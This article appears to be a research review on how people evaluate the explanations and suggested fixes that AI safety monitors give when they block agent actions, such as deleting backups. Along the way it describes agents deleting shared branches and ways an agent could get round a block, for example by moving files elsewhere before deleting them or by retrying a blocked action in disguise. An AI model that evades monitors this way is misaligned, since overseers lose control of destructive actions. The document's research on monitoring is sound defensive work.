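# Human evaluation of explanations and suggested revisions from AI safety monitors

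## What a monitor tells people when it blocks an agent

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, sending messages or editing files. Some of those actions can delete data or expose a password, so developers often place a second program, called a safety monitor (or a guardrail in many papers), between the agent and the computer it works on. The monitor checks each proposed action before it runs and returns a verdict, such as allow or block. Many monitors are language models too, so they can also return an explanation (the monitor's stated reason for its verdict) and a suggested revision (a different action that should be safe and still serve the task).

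OpenAI and Anthropic both ship such monitors with their coding agents, Codex and Claude Code. Anthropic made its monitor the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Both products ask the user to approve many actions when no monitor is running. With a monitor, most actions go through without a prompt, so a block is one of the few times a person has to judge something the agent tried to do, often relying mostly on the monitor's text. Figures on how often a monitor blocks the right actions don't measure whether that text helps the person reading it, because a monitor can give a useless explanation for a correct verdict or a very convincing one for a wrong verdict.

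### The deleted backups

Suppose a user tells an agent to free disk space on a server before a new version of some software goes live. The agent finds a directory of old backups and proposes a command to delete them. The monitor blocks the command. Its explanation is that deleting the backups falls outside the request and that nobody could restore them afterwards. Its suggested revision is to clear the build cache, which holds intermediate files that the software tools can make again.

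The case is invented, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar one adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked for a clean-up of old branches (separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic's reasons for blocking such an action are much the same as in the backup case: the request was vague and the deletion irreversible.

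A block is warranted if the action should not have run as proposed, as it is in the story so far. If the user had already approved the deletion of the old backups, the action should have run and the block would be unwarranted, even though the command and the monitor's message would be identical. Half of the explanation would still be true, since nobody could restore the backups, but the other half would be false. Someone who has only the message cannot tell whether the block is warranted.

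The two versions differ in whether the user consented, and a monitor can miss that consent for different reasons. It may have misread an earlier chat message that gave approval, or the user may have approved the action in a phone call that the session doesn't record. The second mistake is more excusable, but the block is unwarranted in both cases. A monitor can also make the opposite mistake and assume consent that the user didn't give. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its monitor had allowed, it found that in most cases the monitor had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether something the user had said authorized the action.

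### From proposal to block

The agent proposes an action, and the monitor receives the proposal with some context. The action runs only if the monitor allows it. If the monitor blocks the action, it sends back text, which in most designs goes to the agent first. The agent then proposes something else or stops, and at some point a person may have to step in. Designs can vary a lot within this outline, as two research systems from 2026 show.

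*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) is a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases, for agents that operate a desktop computer by mouse and keyboard. It includes its own monitor, which receives the user's original instruction, a screenshot, a structured list of what is on screen, and the proposed action. The monitor classifies the action as allowed, unrelated (off the task but harmless) or unsafe. If the action is unrelated or unsafe, the monitor blocks it and returns brief feedback, and the agent proposes a new action from the same state. The agent gets two retries. If the monitor rejects the second retry too, the run ends and counts as a failure.

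The monitor's prompt limits this feedback to a short account of what the action would do and why the monitor approved or rejected it, a risk level, a risk category and a "harm mechanism", the concrete way in which things would go wrong. It has no field for a suggested revision, which is a little odd because the same prompt requires the monitor to block sweeping actions where safer, more targeted ones exist. In the backup case, this monitor could reject the deletion partly because a better option was available, yet have no set place to name the build cache.

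Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan tested the loop on 45 tasks, each containing a trap. In one, the user wants a spreadsheet exported under its existing name, but the folder already contains a file with that name, so simply exporting the spreadsheet would overwrite it. Without a monitor, the agent completed 62.2% of the tasks safely and 37.8% unsafely. With the monitor, unsafe completions fell to 33.3% and safe ones stayed at 62.2%. Only three runs changed: one unsafe run became a safe success, the retry limit halted another unsafe run, and it also halted a run that had succeeded without the monitor. An unwarranted block may have caused that last failure, though the agent could simply have approached the task differently the second time. Because the experiment measured only outcomes, it can't distinguish poor feedback from good feedback that the agent failed to use, or from hazards that the monitor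 never flagged.

The other system, Caper, runs a command before judging it, because the wording alone may not show what the command will do. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a clean-up command that can delete disposable files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a script it calls. Caper takes a snapshot of the isolated container in which the agent works, runs the command there with the network switched off, and holds back the output. From a log of what happened, it compiles a short effects report that lists changed files, attempted connections and any reading of stored passwords. A language model then reads the report together with the user's task, the conversation and the command, and returns a verdict with a short reason. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the changes. If the model blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot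 and sends the agent the reason, plus a standing instruction to choose a safer alternative and not to retry the same operation in disguise.

The monitor gives terse reasons for its blocks. When a deployment tool turned out to overwrite a source file, the monitor said that overwriting it went beyond the scope of a deployment. The agent then copied the files itself. In another task, a database migration also dropped three tables, and the monitor said that the database had shrunk, with data lost and no backup. The agent made a backup and then ran only the migration script. Nobody had explicitly suggested a backup, but mentioning the missing one comes close to a suggested revision. Wu and colleagues present these as case studies. Their wider experiments vary what the monitor sees, not what the agent reads after a block, so how much the wording contributed is unknown.

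Caper's test set is also a good source of unwarranted blocks. It contains 102 dangerous tasks, each with a "safe twin" that has the same request and command but a harmless tool behind it, so blocking a twin's command is always a mistake. The monitor blocked 61.8% of the twins without the effects report and 1.0% with it. However, the twins only test for mistakes about what a command does. In the backup variant, it is already clear what the command does. A trial run would confirm that the backups disappear, but not whether the user had agreed to it.

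The commercial products can stop this loop and turn to a person. According to *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for its monitor, Codex must respond to a denial by finding a "materially safer" alternative or by stopping to ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews, interrupt the agent's turn. Claude Code falls back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

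*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. The monitor reviewed 720 of them and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. The figures are OpenAI's own, and the company calls the snapshot illustrative. If they are roughly right, few blocks reach a person, and those that do are probably harder than average, because the agent has found no way forward without help.

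### Four readers of one message

The agent is the first reader and in some ways the easiest to write for. It can easily read a long, dense message, and its next action gives some sign of whether the message worked. ToolSafe is another monitor that returns feedback to the agent. The agent needs to know which part of the action was the problem and what would be acceptable, so that it can change course. But a message that reveals exactly what triggered the block also makes the block easier to get around. For example, an agent that learns only that it may not delete files in the backup directory could move them elsewhere and delete them there. After a denial, OpenAI instructs the agent not to attempt such workarounds, and Trębacz and colleagues also watch for attempts to game the monitor.

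The user knows things that the monitor may not, especially what they meant and what they have already approved. For them, the valuable part of the backup message is the claim that the backups fall outside the request, because they can correct that assumption if it is wrong. Claude Code shows its users less than this. Anthropic's configuration guide describes a notice with the name of the matched rule in brackets, such as "Data Exfiltration", and a list of recent denials where the user can look up the command and mark it for a retry. The guide also explains that a general request does not count as consent. For example, asking for the repository to be cleaned up does not authorise overwriting its history, but asking for that exact operation does. A user whose agent was wrongly blocked would want to know this, but can't learn it from the rule name alone.

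Codex has a similar remedy. The user can approve one denied action for one retry. The monitor receives the approval but may still block the action if its policy does not let users override that kind of denial.

A reviewer is whoever decides whether to uphold a block, override it, or accept or edit the suggested revision. Often this is the user, but an organisation may give the job to someone who reviews blocks from many agents and many users, such as an analyst on a security team. The analyst did not write the request and cannot remember approving anything. To check a claim like "outside the request", they need the request itself, the path of the directory, and a pointer to where any approval would be recorded. They also need this information quickly. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) suggests that the explanation people need depends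 on how much time they have and how well they know the task. In one example, it compares a clinician trying to prevent an error at the bedside with a moderator judging a social media post, both of whom have to settle a single case quickly. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, not a finding, but it fits the analyst well.

The developer who repairs the monitor mostly needs what Doshi-Velez and Kim call global explanations, which describe the pattern across many decisions, rather than local ones, which give the reason for a single decision. Trębacz and colleagues list what OpenAI tracks while the monitor is in use, including how often users override it and which commands it flags most. According to Anthropic's guide, repeated denials for the same destination usually mean that the monitor lacks context, which the developer can fix by adding that destination to the list of trusted infrastructure.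 Written explanations also help with diagnosis, because a monitor that misread the user's approval needs a different repair from one that never received it, and the verdict alone looks the same in both cases. This only works if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately reports what produced the verdict. If the word "backups" in a file path triggered the block but the message talks about the scope of the request, the developer will fix the wrong thing.

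### Three grades of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the ways to test whether an explanation is good into three grades, which many researchers who study explanations still use. They were writing about explanations of machine learning models in general, but the grades apply fairly easily to a monitor's explanations, such as the backup message.

Doshi-Velez and Kim's most demanding grade of evaluation is application-grounded evaluation, which tests real users on the real task. For a monitor that blocks agents, the users would be engineers who run deployments with an agent on their own systems. Some would get the explanation and suggested revision with each block, and others only the verdict. The researchers would record whether the engineers upheld the warranted blocks and overrode the unwarranted ones, how long they took, and whether the deployment went ahead with the right files intact.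 Doshi-Velez and Kim also compare the results with how well people do when the explanations are written by other people.

Such a study is the most convincing and the hardest to run. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) found that researchers on language models rarely attempt this grade of evaluation, because it takes a lot of time and each study is tied to one application. Studies of monitors are harder still because blocks are rare. At the rate in OpenAI's snapshot, three in 10,000 actions, a study that needed 200 blocks to reach a person would have to cover more than 600,000 actions. Researchers could plant blocks to speed up the study, but this would make it somewhat less realistic. Companies with a monitor in wide use are much better placed to run one, since they can already count overrides.

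Human-grounded evaluation tests people on a simplified task. Volunteers who have never deployed anything could read the backup case, half of them with the user's earlier approval in the chat and half without it, and decide whether the deletion should go ahead. Such a study costs little, and the researchers know the right answer in advance. Doshi-Velez and Kim also describe tests that don't involve this decision. In the simplest, people see two explanations and pick the better one. In another, they read an explanation and predict what the system would do with a given input, for instance whether the monitor would also block the deletion of temporary files. In a third, they say what would have to change for the verdict to change. For the backups, a good answer is explicit approval from the user. The weakness of these tests is that they are far from the real setting, since a volunteer has no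 deployment waiting and loses nothing if the backups are deleted.

The last grade, functionally-grounded evaluation, uses a proxy measure instead of human participants. A script could check whether the message names the directory and the harm. A model judge (a language model used in place of a human rater) could rate the message's clarity, or the researchers could check whether the agent's next action is safe. These checks can cover thousands of blocks in an afternoon. But Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this kind of evaluation mainly when earlier experiments with people have shown that the proxy tracks something people benefit from, when a method is still immature, or when a human experiment would be unethical. Without those earlier experiments, a high score for naming the directory doesn't show that the message helps people.

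The main evaluations of OSGuard and Caper don't assess the monitor's text, either with human readers or by proxy. Wu and colleagues count harmful outcomes, completed tasks and false blocks. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan compare the monitor's label for each of 324 actions with a human annotator's label. The best model gets 79.9% of them right, and its score would be the same if it returned one stock sentence with every block.

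## When an explanation of a block is useful

An explanation of a block is useful if the reader makes a better decision with it than with the verdict alone, or an equally good decision with less effort, which mostly means in less time. That time includes any spent opening files or phoning a colleague to check a claim.

Decisions based on the verdict alone can be hard to improve on. If a monitor is usually right, a reviewer who upholds every block without reading anything will usually be right too. Suppose that 80 of 100 blocks are warranted. A reviewer who sees only the verdicts looks into each case, upholds 70 of the warranted blocks and overrides 12 of the 20 unwarranted ones, making 82 correct decisions. The monitor then adds persuasive explanations, and the reviewer upholds everything, making 80 correct decisions. By a simple count, the explanations did harm. But they also stopped ten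 more dangerous actions and caused twelve more needless delays. If losing a backup is much worse than a delay, the explanations were worth having, although an instruction never to override a block would have had the same effect. Researchers who measure whether explanations improve decisions therefore have to choose how to weigh allowing a dangerous action against delaying a safe one.

An explanation can be useful because it is correct, plausible or faithful, and these properties are easy to confuse. It is correct if its statements about the action and the circumstances are true. For the backups, this means that nobody could restore them and that the user hadn't asked for their removal. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a reader, and faithfulness is how accurately it reports what produced the verdict. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg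 (2020) argue that researchers often confuse plausibility with faithfulness, and that this is dangerous because a system can easily have one without the other. For example, if a developer trains a separate text generator on explanations that people wrote, its output will probably read well, but nothing ties that output to how the model reached its decision.

The remaining properties concern what the reader can do with the text. An explanation is sufficient if it contains enough for the reader to decide without looking elsewhere. Interpretability researchers also use "sufficiency" to mean whether the words an explanation picks out are enough for the model to make the same prediction (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models*, 2025). An explanation is actionable if the reader can tell from it what to do next, such as approving the deletion explicitly. It is brief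 if the reader can take it in in the time they have, so a message that is brief for a developer may be far too long for an analyst with forty open cases.

### Four messages about the backups

Suppose that the user never approved the deletion, so the block is warranted, but the monitor's message gives the wrong reason, that the directory holds the live customer database. A reader who believes this correctly upholds the block, but would probably have done so from the verdict alone. A more careful reader opens the directory, finds no live database, overrides the block and loses the backups. For this reader, the message was worse than no message. It may still have been faithful, if the monitor did mistake an old copy for the live database.

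Now suppose that the user approved the deletion by phone, so the block is unwarranted. The monitor gives the same message as before, that the deletion falls outside the request and nobody could restore the files. The message is persuasive, and it is also faithful because the monitor had no record of the call. The user can correct the monitor at once, but an analyst on the security team doesn't know about the call. Given only the verdict, the analyst might have phoned the user to ask, but they may not bother after reading a good reason. Because the message helps the user but harms the analyst, a single score cannot capture its usefulness to both.

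A message can also be true but give almost no information. "Violates policy" is correct, brief and, in a weak sense, faithful, but anyone who sees a block can already guess that the action broke some policy. The rule names that Claude Code shows are a little better because they narrow down which policy it was.

Finally, a complete message might run to 1,200 words. It lists every file with its date and size, reproduces the request and the relevant policy, and mentions near the end that the chat contains no approval. At 240 words a minute, it takes five minutes to read. An analyst with one minute gets partway through the file list and never learns that approval is missing, the fact most likely to make them phone the user. Putting that fact in the first line would solve most of the problem without cutting anything, and a developer who investigates the block the next morning may want the whole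 file list.

### Does a useful explanation have to be faithful?

The faulty database message was faithful and did harm, so faithfulness doesn't guarantee usefulness. It could still be a requirement. The argument that only faithful explanations are useful goes like this:

1. An explanation is useful only if it helps the reader decide better, or more cheaply, than the verdict alone.
2. To do that, it must help the reader tell the monitor's right verdicts from its wrong ones.
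3. The reader can only tell them apart by knowing what the monitor based its verdict on. A verdict based on the missing approval deserves more trust than one based on the word "backups" in a file path.
4. Only a faithful explanation gives the reader this knowledge.
5. So only faithful explanations are useful.

An explanation can help a reviewer without saying what the monitor based its verdict on. The reviewer has to decide whether the action should run, and facts about the action can settle that. Suppose a monitor blocks a command because it contains the word "backups", then gives this explanation: "The request covers only temporary files, and no other copy of these backups exists." The explanation is unfaithful because it leaves out the real trigger, but both statements are true. A colleague who had never seen the monitor could have written them after looking at the command. The reviewer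 confirms them in a minute and correctly upholds the block, probably faster than with the verdict alone.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a more extreme case, an imaginary system whose explanations are false. It supposedly highlights the words in a text that led a model to its answer, but it actually highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing than the highlighted commas, so they trust the model more when it is right and do better at their task. The example is fairly artificial, since a program that could detect the model's errors could simply correct them, but a milder version could arise by accident. A monitor might produce fluent reasons in clear cases and muddled ones in the cases it gets wrong, and readers would benefit from the difference. The example is a counterexample to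 the argument above, and Jacovi and Goldberg use it to warn researchers against treating better user performance as evidence of faithfulness.

Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation will ever be strictly faithful, because a short account of a complex process has to leave something out. If only strictly faithful explanations were useful, then none would be. They propose degrees of faithfulness instead, which could differ between tasks or kinds of input. For example, a monitor's reasons might be dependable for file deletions but poor for network requests.

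The best reply in defense of faithfulness is that a developer will fix the wrong thing if the message omits what triggered the monitor. If the word "backups" triggered it, improving how agents receive approvals won't stop the monitor from later blocking an agent that only tries to list the contents of the backup directory. Adding more true facts about the deletion to the message would not have helped, because the fault was in the monitor.

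Reviewers sometimes need the monitor's real reason too. The objection assumes that they can check the facts, but an approval given by phone may be impossible to check before the deployment has to go ahead. The reviewer then has to decide how far to trust the monitor, and it would help to know whether the monitor had looked for an approval. People may also need the real reason because they have to answer for the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case.

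So the argument holds for repair, but not for a reviewer who can check the facts. For that reviewer, it matters more that the message is true and quick to verify.

### Predicting the verdict on a changed case

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, point out that a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, are a perfectly faithful account of how it works, but people can't learn much from reading them. They propose testing an explanation's counterfactual simulatability, which is whether people can use it to predict what the model will do in other cases. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that penguins can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

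For the backup message, a test question could be "Would the monitor still block the deletion if the user had written that the old backups could go?" The message gave two reasons, that the deletion was outside the request and that nobody could undo it. The user's permission would remove only the first reason. A monitor that blocks every irreversible deletion would give the same message and still block this one, though many readers would guess that it would now allow the deletion. Readers could answer the question correctly from a message that read "blocked because the user has not approved this deletion; explicit approval would allow it", provided that the monitor did behave that way.

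Chen and colleagues compute two scores from such questions. Precision is how often the reader correctly predicts what the model does, counting only the cases that the explanation settles. If the explanation settles eight of ten changed cases and the reader is right about six of those eight, precision is 75%. Generality is one minus the average similarity between the settled cases, so it is higher when they are more varied. With precision alone, an explanation could get a perfect score by settling only near-copies of the original case.

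Chen and colleagues tested explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found a precision of about 80% on yes-or-no questions, where random guessing would get 50%. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to find a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork, but when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it answered no. Precision did not correlate with plausibility, so readers could not identify the reliable explanations by how convincing they were. These models are old, but it would be unwise to assume that newer models show the correlation.

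A precision score doesn't show how well people would have predicted without the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) adds that comparison. The predictor gets the original question, the model's answer and the changed question, first without the explanation and then with it. The difference in accuracy is the explanation's contribution. This is the definition of usefulness from the start of this section, with a prediction as the decision.

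Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, made this comparison with people and with model judges on general-knowledge questions. In the human study, they used 50 questions with seven variations each and told participants to predict the model's answer even if they thought it was wrong. Explanations improved predictions for both people and model judges. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and about 15 for a stronger one, because the stronger judge already predicted fairly well on its own. The gain also depended on how Hong and Roth had changed the question. When they added background facts, the stronger judge was right 63% of the time without an explanation, so it had less to gain from one. A reviewer who has the full case file may also gain less from an explanation.

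An explanation's usefulness also depends on how similar the new case is to the original. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that explanations improved predictions less as the researchers changed more features of a case. Knowing why a monitor blocked the deletion of one directory should therefore help more in predicting whether it will block the deletion of another directory than whether it will block an outgoing email.

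Other results are less encouraging. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used five models as predictors, from a small open model to Claude Opus 4.8. Explanations from two Qwen models gave the predictors no advantage over reading the transcript alone. After further training, the explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones worse at predicting, because they contained confident, specific claims about what would change the model's behaviour, and these were often wrong. The paper suggests that its results may differ from those of *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* because the mix of tasks was different. None of these experiments involved a monitor that blocks agent actions, so developers would have to test whether their own monitor's explanations help anyone predict its verdicts.

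Even a good result on counterfactual simulatability would not show the reviewer whether the monitor's verdicts are right. Someone could learn to predict every verdict of a monitor that blocks any command containing the word "backups", and those verdicts could still be wrong. The measure is better suited to the needs of a developer, or of a user who wants to know what to change so that the monitor will allow the action.

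### Deleting the words that the monitor cited

People can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation. When engineers rate the backup message, their ratings measure its plausibility. To test faithfulness, researchers usually change the input and see whether the verdict changes.

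Two recent guardrails have been tested this way. Both check the prompts that people send to a chatbot, not the actions of an agent. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) present LEG, a small classifier that labels a prompt safe or unsafe and marks the words that account for the label. They masked the one, two or three words that LEG had most confidently marked as unsafe, then ran the classifier again. They measured the result with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of unsafe prompts the classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are right. On the AEGIS2.0 dataset, the mid-sized version's score fell from 86.5 to 66.7 with one word masked, 52.0 with two and 40.4 with three. On the WildGuardMix dataset, it fell only from 87.1 to 77.0 with three words masked.

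Islam and Surdeanu conclude that the explanations are faithful. The marked words clearly matter on AEGIS2.0, but on WildGuardMix the classifier mostly still worked with the top three masked, so it must have relied on much else in the prompt. They also didn't test masking random words, which would show how much of the drop comes simply from damaging the text. And masking "kill" in "How to kill someone?" removes most of the danger from the prompt, so a sensible classifier should change its verdict whether or not LEG picked that word.

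They also report how well LEG's marked words match reference labels, but this measures something else. GPT-4o-mini produced the labels, and one human expert who marked 150 prompts agreed with them only moderately. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human reference labels to test faithfulness, because such labels reflect what people think a model should rely on. Labels from a language model have much the same problem.

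ARBITER, which Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) describe in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, is a much larger language model that writes a short case for the prompt being safe and another for it being unsafe, compares them, and returns a verdict. If the verdict is "unsafe", it also lists the exact phrases from the prompt that support it. The researchers tested these phrases by deleting them and measuring how far the model's probability for "unsafe" fell from its starting average of 0.99. With every cited phrase deleted, the average drop was between 0.44 and 0.81, depending on the datasets used for training and testing. The drop was smallest when both were WildGuardMix. There the model still gave "unsafe" an average probability of 0.56, so much of the case against those prompts evidently lay outside the cited phrases.

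The ARBITER test covers only unsafe prompts that the model had correctly flagged. It leaves out false alarms, which correspond to unwarranted blocks and are the cases where a reviewer most needs to know what went wrong. It also leaves out the written reasoning, the part most like a monitor's explanation. In a separate check, two people read 200 of these reasoning texts and found that the final comparison agreed with the verdict about 85% of the time. Some of the other comparisons may have been cut short, because Islam and colleagues limited them to 40 tokens, or about 30 words.

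Deletion tests have a more general weakness when a verdict has two independent causes. Suppose a monitor blocks any action that is irreversible or outside the request. If an action is both, removing either cause leaves the block in place, so the test would make it seem that neither cause mattered, even though each was enough by itself. Jacovi and Goldberg note that such tests assume that the parts of an input contribute independently, but they do not endorse that assumption.

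The backup case is harder still, because the monitor blocked the deletion for lack of an approval in the chat. A tester would have to add an approval, rather than remove text, then run the monitor again and see whether it now allows the deletion.

### Answers from the decision record

Adding an approval and rerunning the monitor directly answers the question "What if I had approved it?" A reader could ask such questions about a real block if the monitor kept a record of its decision that it could query and rerun.

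*Dialogue based Interactive Explanations for Safety Decisions in Human Robot Collaboration* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) outlines a system like this for robots on construction sites. At each step, the robot stores information about the workers, itself and its surroundings, along with the fixed safety limits, the behaviour it chose and any limits the situation breached. In one example, a forklift blocks the view of a robot carrying a steel beam. The robot's confidence in what it can see falls to 0.52, below the required minimum of 0.6, and it slows down.

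A worker can then ask three kinds of question. "Why did you slow down?" is causal, and the robot looks up the limit that triggered the change and answers that visibility was too low. "Why didn't you carry on?" is contrastive, because it asks about an alternative, and the robot finds the limit that carrying on would have violated. "What if I guide you past it?" is counterfactual, so the robot applies the same rules and limits to a hypothetical version of the situation with the worker beside it. If the new situation passes, the robot offers to go on under the worker's guidance.

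The answers about visibility come from the rule that made the decision, so they are faithful to it. This is an advantage over a language model that composes a reason afterwards. But the record only goes back to the reading of 0.52. If a dirty lens had caused the low reading, the explanation would still give poor visibility as the reason, and the worker might go looking for a forklift. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a claim to be interpretable by design still needs testing, and that seems right here too.

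Xu and colleagues have so far shown the idea only in a rule-based simulation and have not tested it with users. They also do not say which rule takes priority when two conflict. In the guidance example, the robot asks the worker to stay within one metre, but elsewhere in the paper it stops when someone comes within 1.5 metres.

A monitor for agents could keep a similar record. Suppose its rule is to block an irreversible deletion unless the user has approved it, and the record for the backups reads "irreversible: yes; approved: no". The causal answer is that the rule requires approval and the monitor found none. If the user asks why the agent can't delete only the backups from before last year, the contrastive answer is that this deletion would also be irreversible and the user hasn't approved it either. If the user asks what would happen if they approved the deletion now, the monitor changes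 "no" to "yes", reapplies the rule and reports that the deletion could go ahead.

A language model would probably have to fill in the record, and it could misread the chat and wrongly enter "approved: no". The record would not show why the model misread the chat, but it would show the user which entry to dispute. A monitor that is a language model with no explicit rule can still run again on a changed case, though its verdict may vary between runs.

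The user could also ask about a different action, such as clearing the build cache. The monitor would apply its rule and answer that this is allowed because the software tools can recreate those files. The rule doesn't cover how much disk space this would free.

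## When a suggested revision is useful

A suggested revision is useful if following it leads to a better outcome than just blocking the action, after which the agent would stop or someone would ask the user. For example, suppose the monitor suggests clearing the build cache to make room for a new version of the software. Even if the monitor's own rule allows this, the suggestion is useless if the cache holds 2 GB and the new version needs 20 GB.

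A suggested revision has to meet several separate conditions to be useful. It has to remove the risk that caused the block and still achieve what the user wanted. The agent has to be able to carry it out, staying within what the user authorised and changing no more than necessary. The revision also has to be better than asking the user or stopping, since one of these is sometimes the best option.

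### Six faulty revisions

Suppose the user needs 20 GB before this afternoon's release and has told the agent that it may clear build caches and move files to the company's archive server. The agent instead tries to delete the backups, and the monitor blocks the deletion and suggests an alternative. Each row below is a separate version of this case with one thing wrong.

| Test | Suggested revision | What is wrong |
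|---|---|---|
| Removes the risk | Move the backups to the archive server and delete the local copies without checking the transfer | If the transfer fails, the backups are gone |
| Keeps the user's goal | Clear the build cache of one small project | This frees 2 GB, so the new version doesn't fit |
| Can be carried out | Clear the main build cache, which belongs to another account | The agent has no permission to delete those files |
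| Stays within what the user authorised | Rent a larger disk | The user never agreed to spend money |
| Changes no more than needed | Clear the build caches of every project on the server | One cache would have been enough, and other teams have to wait while theirs rebuild |
| Beats asking or stopping | Clear the main build cache, which takes 40 minutes to rebuild | The user is online and could have approved the deletion of the backups in seconds |

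The last test overlaps with the others, since asking the user would also be better than most of the suggestions higher in the table. But it isn't redundant, because clearing the cache in the bottom row is safe, frees enough space and is within the user's permission, yet wastes 40 minutes.

Some of these faults are worse than others, and averaging the six tests would hide this. It seems better to report the results separately and to treat the risk and the user's authorisation as conditions that a revision has to meet.

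The tests also conflict. The easiest way to remove the risk is to propose very little. For example, "list the largest directories and wait" can't harm anything, but it doesn't free any space. If researchers score revisions only on safety, overly cautious suggestions like this will score well.

Software repair has the same problem, because a security patch has to fix a vulnerability without breaking the rest of the program. *Why LLMs Fail* (2026) examined 319 patches that language models wrote for 64 vulnerabilities in Java programs. On average, the patches scored 0.832 for preserving the program's behavior but only 0.251 for fixing the security problem. Someone who checked only whether the program still worked would have greatly overrated them. The study also found that 13.2% of the patches didn't compile, so they couldn't run at all.

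A suggested revision can also look plausible and be wrong. *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches* (Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci, 2024) mentions a repair tool that produced ten plausible patches. Four were correct, three closed the vulnerability but broke something else, and three left the vulnerability open. Such mistakes could matter more when they come from a monitor, because an agent may carry out a bad revision at once, while a developer can usually undo a bad patch before it reaches anyone.

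### A repair that comes with a proof

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) searches for a revision to suggest, whereas most monitors that suggest one would have a language model write it. It checks each tool call, an agent's request to use a tool with particular arguments, such as an amount or an account number, against a policy. The policy is a program in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and it contains permits, requirements and prohibitions. LEANGUARD allows a call if at least one permit covers it, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and no rule fails for lack of data.

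After a denial, the repair program looks for different arguments for the same call. It needs to find

x′ in C such that EditOK(x, x′) and D(x′) = allow.

x stands for the original arguments and x′ for the edited ones. C is a list of at most 32 candidate edits, in order of preference. The condition EditOK defines which edits preserve the user's intent. D is the policy's decision on the edited call, with everything else unchanged. The program returns the first edit in the list for which Lean can prove that both conditions hold.

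Sankar and colleagues give the example of an account with a budget of 100 units, of which 60 are already spent. The agent proposes to spend another 70, which would bring the total to 130, so the policy denies the call. An edited amount x′ must satisfy 60 + x′ ≤ 100, so it can be at most 40. Suppose the task allows a smaller amount and the program checks the candidates 60, 50, 40 and 30, in that order. It rejects 60 and 50, which would bring the total to 120 and 110, and returns 40, which brings the total to exactly 100.

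The proof shows that the policy allows a spend of 40 in the account's current state, but not that 40 is the best amount. A spend of 30 would also satisfy both conditions, and the program returns 40 only because it comes earlier in the list. If the list had contained only 60 and 50, the program would have found nothing, even though an acceptable amount existed. If another purchase goes through first, the proof no longer applies and 40 may be too much, so a repaired call still has to pass the ordinary check before it runs.

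The user may still not want to spend 40. If the 70 was a donation, giving 40 probably achieves most of what they intended, but if it was the price of a train ticket, 40 won't buy the ticket and uses up the rest of the budget. The user might prefer to raise the budget or wait until next month, and the program can't find either option by editing the amount. Lean can check that an edit satisfies EditOK, but a person has to decide whether EditOK describes what users want. Whoever writes the condition can decide this once for a whole class of tasks, or the user can decide each time by looking at the revision.

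### Which denials an edit can fix

Sankar and colleagues tested the repair program on denials from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle retail, airline and telecom requests from simulated customers. Of 1,613 denials, only 252 came from argument values, the kind of problem an edit can fix. The program proved a repair for 88 of these, or 35%, in a median time of two milliseconds.

In 534 of the other denials, the agent had to use a different tool, mostly because it had tried to operate the customer's own device. In another 298 it had to take an earlier step first, such as checking who the customer was, and in 185 it needed the customer's approval. In the remaining 344, the agent shouldn't have made any call, because it had already done the action or the policy ruled it out. A monitor that always proposed an alternative action would therefore have been wrong in about a third of all denials,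 where the right response was to ask the customer or leave the action alone.

Most of the 88 repairs were simple. In 64, the program sent a refund to the original payment method, and in another 18 it charged a flight change to a card instead of a travel certificate. The policy allows the card and the customer gets the new flight, but someone who offered a certificate may have been trying to avoid paying with money. LEANGUARD has a safeguard for this. A customer's confirmation covers only one exact action with its arguments, so the agent would have to ask again before taking the edited action.

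The program ran only after the conversations had ended, so no agent received a repair. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the suggested call on its own. Agents completed the task in 16 of those 22 cases, compared with only 7 of the other 66. This suggests the repairs were often good, although an agent that found the right call by itself was probably doing better on the task anyway.

Sankar and colleagues tested a weaker kind of help while the agents were working. After a denial, some agents learned only that the call had not run. Others also received the names of the rules the call had broken and a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange. Five Qwen models made 719 blocked calls in total with this feedback and 983 without it. They met the missing requirement and then carried out the action for 9.1% of denied actions with feedback and 5.5% without it.

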